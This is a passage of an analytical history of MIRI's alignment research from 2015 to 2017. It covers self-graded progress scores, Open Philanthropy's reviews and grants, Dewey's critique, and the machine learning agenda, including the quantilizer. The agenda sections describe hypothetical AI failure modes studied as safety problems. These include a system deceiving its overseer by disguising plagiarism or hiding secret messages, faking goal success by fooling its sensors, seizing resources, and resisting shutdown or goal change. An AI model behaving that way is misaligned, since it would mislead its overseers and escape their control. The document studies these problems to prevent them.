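MIRI scored each area by its largest single result, so ten modest results in one year earned the same 3 as one. It warned that three scores of 1 do not add up to a 3. MIRI counted results it had not yet written up but left out research it did not expect to make public soon, which excluded most of the 2017 directions.

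Eight of the fifteen predictions were exactly right, four were too low and three were too high. This is a respectable record for basic research, but it is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because the people who ran the research also graded it and MIRI published two of the three years' predictions late. MIRI first published its expectations for 2015 in July 2016, in *2015 in review* (2016), when the results were already in. Soares made his 2016 predictions early that year, but MIRI (2016) published them only in August, in a post where he also wrote that a sizable new result on logical uncertainty was on its way. Readers therefore could not check that he had predicted a 5 before he knew of that result. Soares published the 2017 predictions in the spring of that year.

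The 5 for logical uncertainty in 2015 was mainly for dividing the problem into two parts. A good reasoner's probabilities should respect known logical relations, so that two claims that cannot both be true never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. They should also respect observed patterns, such as the frequency of each digit in π. MIRI's researchers found an algorithm for each requirement, but the two algorithms seemed incompatible. Logical induction satisfied both requirements and earned the 5 for 2016. MIRI considered it "by a significant margin" its largest progress on the problem, but 2016 got the same score as 2015 because the scale stops at "sizable".

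In 2015 Soares publicly named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. A year later he credited logical induction with serious progress on two of them, and maybe three.

Progress in Vingean reflection twice exceeded MIRI's predictions. MIRI's researchers had seen no major advance there since late 2012 and planned to give it less attention in 2016, so Soares predicted a score of 1 for that year. Logical induction then solved a number of outstanding problems about self-trust, and the area got a 4. Soares predicted another 1 for 2017 and the area got another 4, apparently for progress on the tiling problem that MIRI had reported but not published. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) treats the 2016 result as some evidence that logical uncertainty is central to the whole subject. The two results also suggest that MIRI could not tell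 in advance which problems it would make progress on.

Progress on error tolerance fell short of expectations. Soares expected modest progress in both 2015 and 2016, and MIRI rated both years "limited". It gave two possible explanations for 2015: corrigibility might be less tractable than its researchers had thought, or they might need a better theory of logical uncertainty before they could formalize corrigibility properly. It said the 2016 work was still very preliminary and that its researchers had spent less time on research than planned, partly because they were writing up results and proposals. Soares came to regard the time spent drafting write-ups as one of MIRI's main errors that year, and MIRI planned to write fewer papers in 2017. That made sense if MIRI was mainly short of research time, but outsiders were then asking for a clearer case for the work.

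Value specification did little better, and across the three years neither area rose above "weak-to-modest".

### The regrouped record

Converting the old scores to Garrabrant's four headings made MIRI's 2016 predictions look more accurate than they had been, as MIRI itself acknowledged. For each year, MIRI gave robust delegation the highest of the three scores for Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification. In 2016 these areas had scored 4, 1 and 2 respectively, against predictions of 1, 3 and 3, so all three predictions were wrong. Under the new heading, this became a single score of 4 against a prediction of 3. MIRI printed the old categories underneath.

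Taking the highest score followed the rule that a rating reflects the largest result, so it was not underhand. But when MIRI (2018) published its review of 2017 that November, it gave only the new headings and left out the warning.

| Heading | 2015 rated (predicted) | 2016 rated (predicted) | 2017 rated (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded world-models | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 2 (2) |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
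| Robust delegation | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 4 (1) |

This version contains no score of 1 and omits MIRI's two ratings of "limited" for its work on error tolerance.

The November 2018 review also gives the 2016 prediction for embedded world-models as 3, but the April 2017 post and the 2018 plans both give 5. In August 2016 Soares wrote that he had predicted "sizable" progress in that area, and the annual review published in March 2017 repeats the word. The 3 is wrong, and is probably a slip, since 3 was the prediction for 2015. The mistake makes a correct prediction look incorrect, and makes logical induction look like more of a surprise than MIRI had reported at the time.

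For February to December 2018, Garrabrant predicted modest progress (3) in embedded world-models and decision theory, and weak-to-modest progress (2) in robust delegation, subsystem alignment and a new category for everything else. The next annual review was the natural place to score these predictions. In November 2018, MIRI apologised for the lateness of its 2017 review and said it planned to publish the next one in the first quarter of 2019.

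### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy found MIRI unusually hard to assess because few people outside MIRI had both the technical background and any familiarity with its aims. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results and received five, all from the previous 18 months. The selection leaned towards newer staff at the request of Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether an additional hire would contribute much. Open Philanthropy also wanted to avoid MIRI's joint work with Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

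Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. All five therefore belonged to what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", the part of the agenda that covers world-models, logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection. The reviewers assessed no work on corrigibility or human values.

Christiano and three other advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up four of the papers so that two advisers read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed these papers. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, saw a presentation of it and wrote reviews. Dewey also spent about 100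 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer, and afterwards the staff and advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on the agenda and, tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Its advisers mostly doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. The reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarised the advisers' view by comparing the reviewed output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

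That comparison stung, and it was a little unfair as a verdict on the whole institute. The selection favoured work by new staff and did not include a written version of MIRI's best result. It also left out a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which a leading AI conference had accepted and which Soares expected reviewers to like better. Still, MIRI had chosen the results itself, within Open Philanthropy's limits, as examples of its best recent work.

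### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy compiled public reviews of three of the papers in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The reviewers liked *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, best. HOL is a formal logic in which computers check mathematical proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar wanted it to reason about its own proofs, as a self-updating program would have to.

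Because of the Löbian obstacle, a formal system cannot prove that all its own conclusions are true, but it can prove this for a slightly weaker system. Fallenstein and Kumar measured strength by how many extremely large sets a system assumes to exist. A system that assumes six can prove the reliability of one that assumes five, and the chain can be made as long as needed by starting with a system that assumes enough. The external reviewer thought this was the first working demonstration of such a chain in a general-purpose logic, and roughly estimated that only about 20 people in the world could have started the project immediately. The reviewer mainly regretted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

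The two advisers who read the paper also respected it but doubted that it mattered. Both expected practical AI systems to reason with probabilities or rules of thumb, not by proving theorems, and one suggested letting each agent trust its successors down to a fixed number of generations. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, replied that MIRI did not expect real systems to be theorem provers either, but used logic because it was the best available language for claims about what programs do. He argued that a fixed number of generations would avoid the problem without explaining why the best models of reasoning break down when they refer to themselves, which MIRI wanted to understand. He added that heuristics approximating a method that does not work probably won't work well either.

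The reviewers liked the two papers on logical uncertainty much less. *Inductive Coherence* contains the method for respecting logical relations, which assigns probabilities that settle down over time but has a doubly exponential running time. If the number of steps were 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the fifth stage would take about four billion steps and the sixth about 18 billion billion. One external reviewer added that a person who had to act before the probabilities settled could not tell how far off the probabilities were. An adviser noted that the paper concerns how strong a reasoner eventually becomes, but a reasoner that meets its standard could still be confidently wrong at any given time, and a weak reasoner could be perfectly safe if it knew how uncertain to be.

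Soares agreed that the paper lacked natural examples. He answered the criticism about speed by saying that existing theories of ideal induction cannot be computed at all, so for MIRI's purposes "doubly exponential" mostly meant "computable", which was progress. This is fair if one judges the paper as a first step in theory. But it doesn't answer the adviser's complaint that the guarantees come only in the long run, a complaint that applies equally to logical induction.

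*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* contains the other method, for learning patterns. It studies a forecaster who combines the advice of several experts but learns the outcomes later and later, as happens when waiting for ever longer computations to finish. An external reviewer thought the paper's negative result trivial. If the result of step n arrives after a delay of eⁿ steps, the forecaster has seen only six results by step 1,000, too few for anyone to pick out the best expert. The positive result is that the forecaster can eventually match an expert whose predictions are as good as the evidence allows, if the group contains one. The same reviewer found it odd to use unlimited computing power on a question that arises only because computing power is limited. The other external reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results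 in a day or two.

The first reviewer also asked why the paper ignored the standard method, which weights experts by past performance. Soares had a good answer. The paper describes an environment in which outcomes come in longer and longer batches, a single coin toss fixes every outcome in a batch, and the forecaster learns nothing until the batch ends. After a batch of heads, the standard method gives the most weight to the expert who always predicts heads, though the next toss may well be tails. The same reviewer found gaps in the proof and could not confirm the main theorem, though the proof looked repairable. Soares conceded that it was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, published clarifications.

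The reviewers' ranking is almost the reverse of MIRI's. The two papers they thought slight covered the two halves of the division that MIRI had called its most important advance of 2015, and for which it gave itself a 5. The paper that impressed them belonged to Vingean reflection, where MIRI gave itself a 3. Soares explained the difference by saying that neither of the two papers was particularly compelling alone. MIRI was interested because the simple methods for the two tasks would not fit together, and the attempt to reconcile them had led to logical induction. MIRI's researchers do seem to have seen something that the reviewers missed. But the reviewers were assessing separate papers and were not obliged to anticipate a theorem that MIRI had not yet published.

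### Soares's predictions of the reviews

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict what the external reviewers would think. Soares gave these probabilities, in per cent.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25 | 65 | 10 | One reviewer, very favourable |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20 | 60 | 20 | Two reviewers, neither much impressed |
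| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35 | 57 | 8 | Two reviewers, both critical |
| *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft | 40 | 35 | 25 | Very mixed reviews |

He was broadly right that the reception would be cool, though he was too pessimistic about the HOL paper. He correctly predicted that reviewers would complain about missing simplifications that are standard in the field. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect.

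MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had far more time for discussion. Yudkowsky explained in an email before the reviews that he thought progress in AI safety mainly meant conceptual clarity, such as realising that utility indifference is an open problem. He thought techniques that worked in a real system would probably have simple core ideas, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem. Where MIRI's current solution looked hard, he wrote, its researchers were "flailing around" in a confusing subject.

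This argument has some merit, since many good ideas look obvious afterwards and academic reviewers do reward difficulty. But if it is right, MIRI's funders learn almost nothing from a negative review, and a positive review may only show that the proof was hard. One critic at the time doubted that even experts in the field needed long conversations with MIRI to appreciate the work, especially since some of Open Philanthropy's reviewers had worked with MIRI before. Soares hoped the work would become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving problems or failing to solve them.

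### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead. It made the grant partly in case its own judgement of MIRI was wrong. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others had, and of the advisers, Christiano had thought about these questions the longest and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also valued a group that thought so differently from everyone else in the field, and it gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001. A small part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

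Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's idiosyncratic and sometimes undiplomatic style had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and it was concerned that only one recent hire, Taylor, had much machine learning experience. It expected to renew the grant after a year. After two years it would want a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

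Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) records a renewal grant of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. It explains that the 2016 grant was far smaller because Open Philanthropy was unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had difficulty evaluating the technical quality of the work. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the funder's opinion of MIRI's technical output had improved because of logical induction. A machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, rated outstanding by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers, had reviewed that work very positively.

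The critic who doubted that experts needed so much explanation also bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable. Carl Shulman took the other side and won, and the money went to MIRI.

The new evidence behind this change of mind was one strong researcher's praise for a single result. The praise helped to show that MIRI could do first-rate technical work, which the 2016 papers had left in doubt. It had less bearing on whether such work would make AI safer, which had been the more serious reservation. In 2019 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, but its view of the basic arguments for and against MIRI had changed little.

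### Dewey's critique

Dewey took up the question of relevance in 2017. He wanted to state the best argument for highly reliable agent design before saying why he doubted it. MIRI had also been working on the argument, and announced that Taylor had written up the key motivations for the research, following an earlier post on why its researchers and Christiano had chosen different directions.

Soares had given one motivation for the work in his reply to the reviewers. He described a function that takes an AI system's next action and returns a number for how good the universe will be if the system takes it. The whole problem of AI is then to find an action that makes the number large. Nobody can calculate the function, so the system needs a principled way to be uncertain about its output, which is the subject of logical uncertainty. Someone also has to define "if the system takes it", which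 is the subject of decision theory. Soares found it worrying that nobody knew how to do either properly, even in principle.

Dewey and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write down detailed versions of MIRI's case, and he found none of them very persuasive. He fell back on a simpler argument. Advanced AI will change the world enormously, and at some point people may lose the ability to intervene. If its designers have no satisfactory account of how it should reason and decide, they will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so they should work out such an account first. This is an argument for basic science as protection against unforeseen problems, and it does not depend on any particular puzzle, such as the prisoner's dilemma between copies, causing a particular accident.

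Dewey agreed that AIXI, Solomonoff's theory and causal decision theory were unsatisfactory in most or all of the ways MIRI said they were. He also agreed that people should be very worried about an advanced system if they had no description of what it was doing that made them confident in it, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would supply one. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious test, since it was already close to what MIRI wanted. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but that was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

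His second doubt was that so few AI researchers had taken up the work. He considered whether MIRI's style and communication were the only reason, because he had seen this happen in philosophy. The few philosophers he knew who had seriously studied MIRI's decision theory convinced him that it was a significant advance, yet hardly anyone in the field had championed it. But he did not think the same explanation held for AI researchers. The 2016 reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had recognised the HOL paper as impressive, which would be strange if MIRI's style had simply put them off.

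Dewey also thought it would be better to train AI systems directly to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, an approach he took largely from Christiano. He put the chance that MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned systems at about 20 per cent, assuming that the theory matured and that researchers did little other alignment work. Once he allowed for other alignment work, his estimate fell to around 10 per cent. He stressed that these figures were rough and gave a lot of weight to the disagreement of thoughtful people at MIRI.

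Ten per cent is a low estimate, but both sides thought the stakes were high enough that it was hardly a dismissal. Soares responded publicly to Dewey's critique, and the two organisations went on talking. Soares had already said in 2016 what he thought divided them. He expected alignment to be much harder without a principled understanding of how a system reasons, and he thought basic research had a better chance of changing which kind of AI came first. A review of mathematical papers could not settle either disagreement. Dewey's evidence bears on the second, since a theory that attracts few AI researchers is unlikely to redirect the field. In 2017, though, MIRI could still hope that logical induction would attract more.

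### Points of agreement

MIRI and its outside reviewers disagreed less about the facts than the tone of the reviews suggests. Both thought logical induction was MIRI's strongest result. Soares said he agreed with "pretty much all" of one of the harshest external reviews, including its judgment that the algorithm in *Asymptotic Convergence* added little to existing knowledge. He also saw no disagreement about how likely people were, by default, to build the first smarter-than-human systems without deeply understanding how they reason. MIRI saw this as a reason to work on the theory, while Open Philanthropy's advisers, for the same reason, expected that nobody would use it.

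MIRI and the outside reviewers also implicitly agreed about where the agenda was weakest. Open Philanthropy's advisers consistently found corrigibility and value specification more promising than the theory of ideal reasoning, and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, was already publishing on the first two. MIRI had given itself its lowest marks in these two areas, where outsiders most wanted answers, and had made its fastest progress on the questions they thought least likely to help. MIRI had already decided to give error tolerance and value specification more attention, under the machine learning agenda that Taylor led.

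## The machine learning agenda of 2016 and its end in 2017

Taylor announced MIRI's machine learning agenda in a May 2016 post. MIRI's researchers had tried to keep agent foundations independent of when AGI would arrive and whether it would resemble the machine learning of the day. Taylor thought recent progress in deep learning, the training of large neural networks, showed that fairly simple methods could be very powerful and general. She therefore asked the narrower question of what would follow if techniques similar to the machine learning of the day succeeded in creating AGI.

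Taylor, LaVictoire and Andrew Critch planned to spend most of their time on this question for at least a year. Taylor and Critch had joined in 2015, and the three made up half of MIRI's six-person research team at the end of that year. The rest would continue working on agent foundations.

In October 2016, Taylor explained that the group had asked what research they would do if they knew that AGI would be possible in about 20 years, with technology much like deep learning. Someone replying in the comments on *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, a post from the same month, called this a "relatively pessimistic scenario" because it would leave little time for alignment research and the systems would be hard to understand.

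MIRI usually tried to do work that others would not, and when asked why it was moving into machine learning, Taylor conceded that others might eventually study some of the same problems, perhaps much later. But she argued that if AGI came soon, less safety research would have been done by the time it arrived, which made work on that case more valuable. She also found machine learning systems easier to think about because they were concrete, and she hoped that good early papers would give other researchers something to build on.

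*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, listed problems that researchers could study by experiment in existing systems. Its authors included Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, the four advisers who read MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy. In *New paper*, the July post that introduced the full agenda, MIRI described its own list as less focused on present-day systems than theirs but closer to machine learning than agent foundations.

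### Machines with limited tasks

Taylor focused on task-directed AI, which carries out instructions of limited scope. She contrasted it with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a sovereign, a system that tries to improve the world on a large scale over the long term. Tasks in this sense include building a million houses and curing cancer, but not learning human values and then doing whatever people would approve of on reflection.

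In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, Taylor hoped that task-directed AI would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe. People could then build more ambitious systems with less time pressure. They would help the task-directed system clarify its goal and judge its plans, but the system would do most of the intellectual work, ideally without needing much more computing power than an unsafe competitor. She was not confident that AGI would come within a couple of decades, that it would resemble machine learning, or that task-directed AI was the right thing to build. But she thought the combination of all three was plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives.

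A task is easier to state than human values, but a system can still pursue it in unsafe ways. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the paper by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues that set out the agenda, gives the example of asking a system for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease. The system might propose renting computers to search through possible remedies, or it might propose filling the world with robotic laboratories that work very fast and damage the biosphere. The problem is how to get the first kind of plan reliably without listing everything that could be wrong with the second.

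They set a high standard for solutions. A method had to keep working on systems far more capable than any in existence, so it could not rely on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy. It also could not require too many resources. They had in mind guarantees that a system would make "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. They rejected conformal prediction, an established method that gives a set of possible answers containing the right one about 95 per cent of the time, because a single error in their setting could do great harm. This standard suited the danger they were worried about, but it excluded most of what machine learning researchers would have called progress.

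### Relying on human judgement

Three of the eight problems concern systems that make up for their limitations by relying on people.

Taylor and colleagues took the first of these, inductive ambiguity identification, from the 2014 agenda. MIRI's example is a program that learns to recognise tanks in photographs. If every training photograph with a tank is cloudy and every one without a tank is sunny, the program can classify them all correctly by measuring brightness. Given a picture of a tank in sunshine, it should detect that the training examples do not determine the answer and ask a person.

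One existing approach, called "Knows What It Knows" learning, keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far, answers only when they all roughly agree, and otherwise asks a person. If the person's answers are always reliable, each one eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with 100 hypotheses, one of them correct, asks at most 99 questions and never makes a mistake. But the guarantee fails if none of the hypotheses is correct, which is normal for a program that has to model a complicated world. Efficient versions existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, not for neural networks.

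Robust human imitation means training a system to do what a trusted person would do if given time to think. In one standard method, an imitator produces answers while a second program, the distinguisher, tries to tell them apart from human ones. The imitator learns only what the distinguisher can check, so if the distinguisher can check grammar but not content, the imitator will learn to write grammatical nonsense. Taylor and colleagues also wondered whether imitation could work for hard tasks, since learning engineering might be easier for a machine than learning a detailed psychological model of an engineer.

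In informed oversight, a person rewards a system for good work but may not be able to tell whether the work is good. A system that writes stories, for example, could copy one from an obscure book and disguise the copying. Disguising the copying is easier than detecting it, so the system could fool a judge at least as intelligent as itself. Christiano had suggested that the system produce a report with each story, such as a list of the works it had borrowed from, and that its trainers reward informative reports even when they lower the mark for the story. Nobody knew what such a report should contain in general. A list of borrowed works would reveal plagiarism but not a secret message in the text or a kind of cheating nobody had thought of.

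### Acting without supervision

The other five problems concern systems that pursue goals in the world on their own.

The agenda's fourth problem is how to give a machine learning system a goal about the world itself. Goals are usually defined by what the system's sensors report, and MIRI pointed out that tricking the sensors into perceiving a strawberry is different from having a strawberry in the room. Taylor and colleagues worked through a possible method, using a sandwich as the example. A person puts a sandwich in the room, and the system records the state of its world model at that point. It then scores any other state by how closely a short summary of that state matches a short summary of the recorded one.

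The approach works only if the summary distinguishes a room with a sandwich from a room with a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale. They suggested choosing the summary that best predicts the system's future observations, since moving the camera would expose the photograph. However, a system could connect its sensors to a virtual world in which every later observation is what a real sandwich would produce. To prevent this, they also suggested requiring the summary to change slowly. Just before the system enters the virtual world, it can still look around and see no sandwich, so its summary is far from the target. If the summary can't jump, it will still be far from the target a moment later. The idea is ingenious, but they had not formalised it.

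Conservative concepts are meant to stop a system from satisfying a request with an abnormal example. A system that has studied 100 burritos and has to make more might make tiny ones, because they are cheap to make and still count as burritos. A definition that admits only exact copies of the 100 would also be useless, and it was unclear how to define a sensible middle ground. MIRI used the example of a cooking robot to distinguish this problem from that of ambiguity. If the fridge is nearly empty and the robot is unsure whether the family cat is food, a robot that detects ambiguity stops and asks, while one with a conservative concept of food leaves the cat alone.

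Research on impact measures looks for a general penalty on side effects. For example, a system that has to build a house for a homeless family should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had proposed predicting a few features of the world with and without the system's plan, and penalising the difference. But the penalty also covers the changes in the family's life once they have a home, so the system could get a better score by building the house and keeping the family out. Taylor and colleagues thought one might exempt the effects that follow from the finished house. The family could then move in, but the exemption would also cover harmful effects, such as the house later collapsing on them.

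Averting instrumental incentives is the general form of the shutdown problem, covering every incentive that almost any goal would create, such as the incentive to gather resources. Taylor and colleagues wanted a single method that would remove all of these incentives, including ones nobody had foreseen. They thought it was not enough for a system to defer to people because it is unsure what they want, since the incentives would return once it became confident in a wrong answer. If it decided that people ultimately value only the feeling of pleasure, for example, it might seize resources to put as many of them as possible on opiates. For the narrower problem of switching a system from one goal to another, they listed much the same requirements that Soares and colleagues had failed to satisfy all at once in 2015.

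### Mild optimisation and the quantilizer

The remaining problem, mild optimisation, is how to make a system that doesn't try too hard. Setting a modest goal is not enough, because a machine that has to make 1,000 paperclips might use every resource it can get to make certain that there are 1,000. Bostrom had suggested a system that accepts any plan that is good enough, but the first plan it considers may be extreme. If the system needs a 99.9 per cent chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, a plan to make as many as physically possible would qualify.

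Taylor had proposed a different answer before the agenda existed. The abstract of her paper on it, which appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes a machine that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A maximiser takes the plan with the highest expected profit, whatever else that plan does. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted range of actions, such as the plans a careful human trader might choose, each with the probability that the trader would choose it. It ranks these plans by expected profit, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability.

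A quantilizer limits expected harm even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of q in the trusted range, so the quantilizer multiplies each one's probability by 1/q to make the total 1. It gives every other plan probability zero. If the trader would choose plan a with probability γ(a), the quantilizer therefore chooses it with probability at most γ(a)/q. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm done by plan a. Expected harm is the sum over all plans of probability times harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most the sum of γ(a)c(a)/q, which is 1/q times the trader's.

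In an invented example, the trader is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, which earn $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $1 million. The most profitable plan also causes a crash that does $10 million of damage, but the machine's goal does not include that damage.

| Fraction of the range kept (q) | Plans left | Average profit | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent (same as the trader) | 1,000 | $500,500 | $10,000 |
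| 10 per cent | 100 | $950,500 | $100,000 |
| 1 per cent | 10 | $995,500 | $1 million |
| 0.1 per cent (same as a maximiser) | 1 | $1 million | $10 million |

With q at 10 per cent, the machine earns nearly twice as much as the trader, and the damage is small compared with the profit. At 1 per cent it earns slightly more, but the expected damage exceeds the profit. The damage in each row is exactly 1/q times the trader's $10,000 because the harmful plan is at the top of the ranking, the worst place for it. If the plan had been unprofitable, the quantilizer would have dropped it.

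No other way of choosing from the range does better against this worst case. If only the hidden harm's average over the trusted range is known, the harm could be concentrated on any plan. To keep expected harm within 1/q times that average, a machine must therefore never choose a plan more than 1/q times as often as the trader would. The most profitable way to choose within this limit is to pick the best plan as often as allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what the quantilizer does.

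The bound is less reassuring for difficult tasks. Choosing from the top 1 per cent is much like drawing 100 plans from the trusted range and taking the best, so it finds only plans that the trader would have found fairly soon by chance. If one plan in a billion would cure cancer, q must be about one in a billion, and under the bound the harm can then be up to a billion times the average. One critic compared a quantilizer to a perfect optimiser that must specify its strategy in fewer than log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 6.6 bits when q is 1 per cent. The critic considered the idea a failure because MIRI's researchers were already dissatisfied with proposals to control an AI by restricting its communication with the world.

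Taylor and colleagues wrote that the main problem was finding a range of actions in which a random action is safe but a random action from its top 1 per cent would probably solve the task. Human behaviour is the natural candidate, and it probably works best for tasks that people can nearly do already.

The proof also assumes that whatever the designers left out of the goal can only be a harm, as *When to use quantilization* makes explicit. If ordinary traders do some good that nobody wrote down, such as warning clients off bad investments, the top plans may do none of it, and the bound does not count that as a loss. The average hidden harm must also be small. The justification is that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out the mistakes that he or she often makes. That is reasonable for common mistakes but less reassuring about rare and enormous ones,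 which a record of ordinary behaviour may not reveal.

The bound also weakens when a system makes many choices in a row. If it takes ten steps, each from the top 10 per cent of what a person might do at that point, a particular sequence can be up to 10¹⁰, or ten billion, times as likely as it would be for the person. The bound is then practically useless against harm that comes from a whole sequence. The system could quantilize over complete plans instead, but someone would then have to supply a trusted range of complete plans.

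### What the agenda produced

The best-known idea associated with the agenda predates it, and little work followed. In August 2016 MIRI expected "modest progress" from Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch, Armstrong and Ryan Carey, while Soares and Yudkowsky divided their time between these problems and writing for a wider audience. Soares thought it was harder to predict whether there would be big breakthroughs, because the programme was so new.

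Taylor made the most progress on ambiguity. She asked when a learner with wrong initial beliefs, Q, could do nearly as well as one with the correct beliefs, P. She assumed that Q gives every possibility at least 1/k of the probability that P gives it. If k is 10 and P gives a possibility 50 per cent, Q must give it at least 5 per cent. One can think of Q as a mixture of several views of the world, one of which is right, though the learner does not know which. Early results suggested that such a learner could do well in at least some settings without catastrophic errors. Taylor and Carey posted further results on MIRI's research forum, including one on learning when some mistakes are catastrophic.

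Critch's main publication of the period, a paper on how a machine should balance the interests of several people over time, did not directly address any of the eight problems. In February 2017, MIRI (2017) listed it beside a forum post on machines that gather resources on a user's behalf, which was relevant to instrumental incentives. Carey wrote a paper in 2017 about failures of corrigibility in a framework from Stuart Russell's group, in which a machine and a person cooperate to achieve the person's aims. MIRI counted the paper under robust delegation, one of the headings for agent foundations. MIRI also held a workshop on the machine learning agenda that year.

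None of this was the impressive work that Open Philanthropy had hoped to see from the new agenda.

### Why the work stopped

Taylor gave the fullest account of the agenda's end in a 2017 personal statement, *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* (AAMLS was MIRI's abbreviation for it). She wrote that progress since the paper had been slow. Her work with Carey on ambiguity now seemed to her a dead end, though she was not very sure. On many of the other problems, she wrote, she and her colleagues understood the questions slightly better, but still vaguely, and had made no concrete progress towards solutions.

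Taylor thought the main reason was that the problems were very difficult. The group had mostly picked them because they seemed important and "plausibly solveable". Typically they had a flawed method, such as using a reward signal to stand for a goal in the world, and a vague feeling that something better must be possible because people manage it. In the work on logical uncertainty, by contrast, researchers had a strong intuition, before anyone found logical induction, that some method would solve many of the problems in the long run. Taylor concluded that such an intuition is a better guide to what to work on, because even if it is wrong, research can test the definite idea behind it.

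The agenda also covered more of the alignment problem than agent foundations did. Its researchers assumed that developers would have powerful learning methods and studied how to use them safely, so they had to deal directly with problems such as specifying a goal in the world. Taylor preferred theory to experiment, but the problems turned out not to suit pure theory. Researchers working on logical uncertainty could list the properties they wanted and check a proposal against the list, but Taylor was not even sure that the problem of environmental goals had a recognisable mathematical statement.

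MIRI had hoped in 2013 to turn its philosophical problems into mathematical ones, but Taylor now thought that several essential safety problems were philosophically hard, and that attempts to formalise current ideas about them would fail because the ideas were confused. When she tried to imagine a proof that would make her confident in a solution, she could not say what its premises or conclusion would be.

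Her other explanation was that she had spent most of the period on other work. She worked on logical induction around September 2016, and in November and December on why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed. She then turned to a problem about whether ideal predictors can be trusted, and after that to strategy and how groups form beliefs. The post dates the last two to early 2016, but they seem to belong to early 2017. She thought this was mostly the right use of her time, though it "made the official story somewhat misleading" because she was officially leading the agenda.

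Taylor spoke only for herself, and neither LaVictoire nor Critch appears to have published a comparable explanation. In its review of 2017, published in November 2018, MIRI wrote briefly that it had reduced the work that year, and that the problems were highly important but so far "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. In a separate passage on spending, MIRI wrote that the researchers on the agenda had moved on to other projects, on good terms, and that this was the largest reason it spent less than forecast. It spent just under $2.1 million in total, against a central forecast of $2.25 million.

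Rob Bensinger of MIRI later accepted both explanations, that the problems were too hard and that the staff left. He agreed with an outsider that MIRI had never done much work on the agenda because the key researchers left. He added that those who remained still looked at the problems from time to time, but mostly did not find them tractable enough to focus on heavily.

The loss of staff cannot be the whole explanation, because the work had slowed before the researchers left. By Taylor's account, the agenda's leader was mostly working on other subjects within months of its launch. MIRI could probably have rebuilt the group if it had wanted to. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, and hired several researchers. In October 2016 it had hoped to hire two people for agent foundations and then a couple for machine learning. But in April 2017 it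 announced that it would put more effort into research it did not intend to publish, and it was recruiting engineers for that work.

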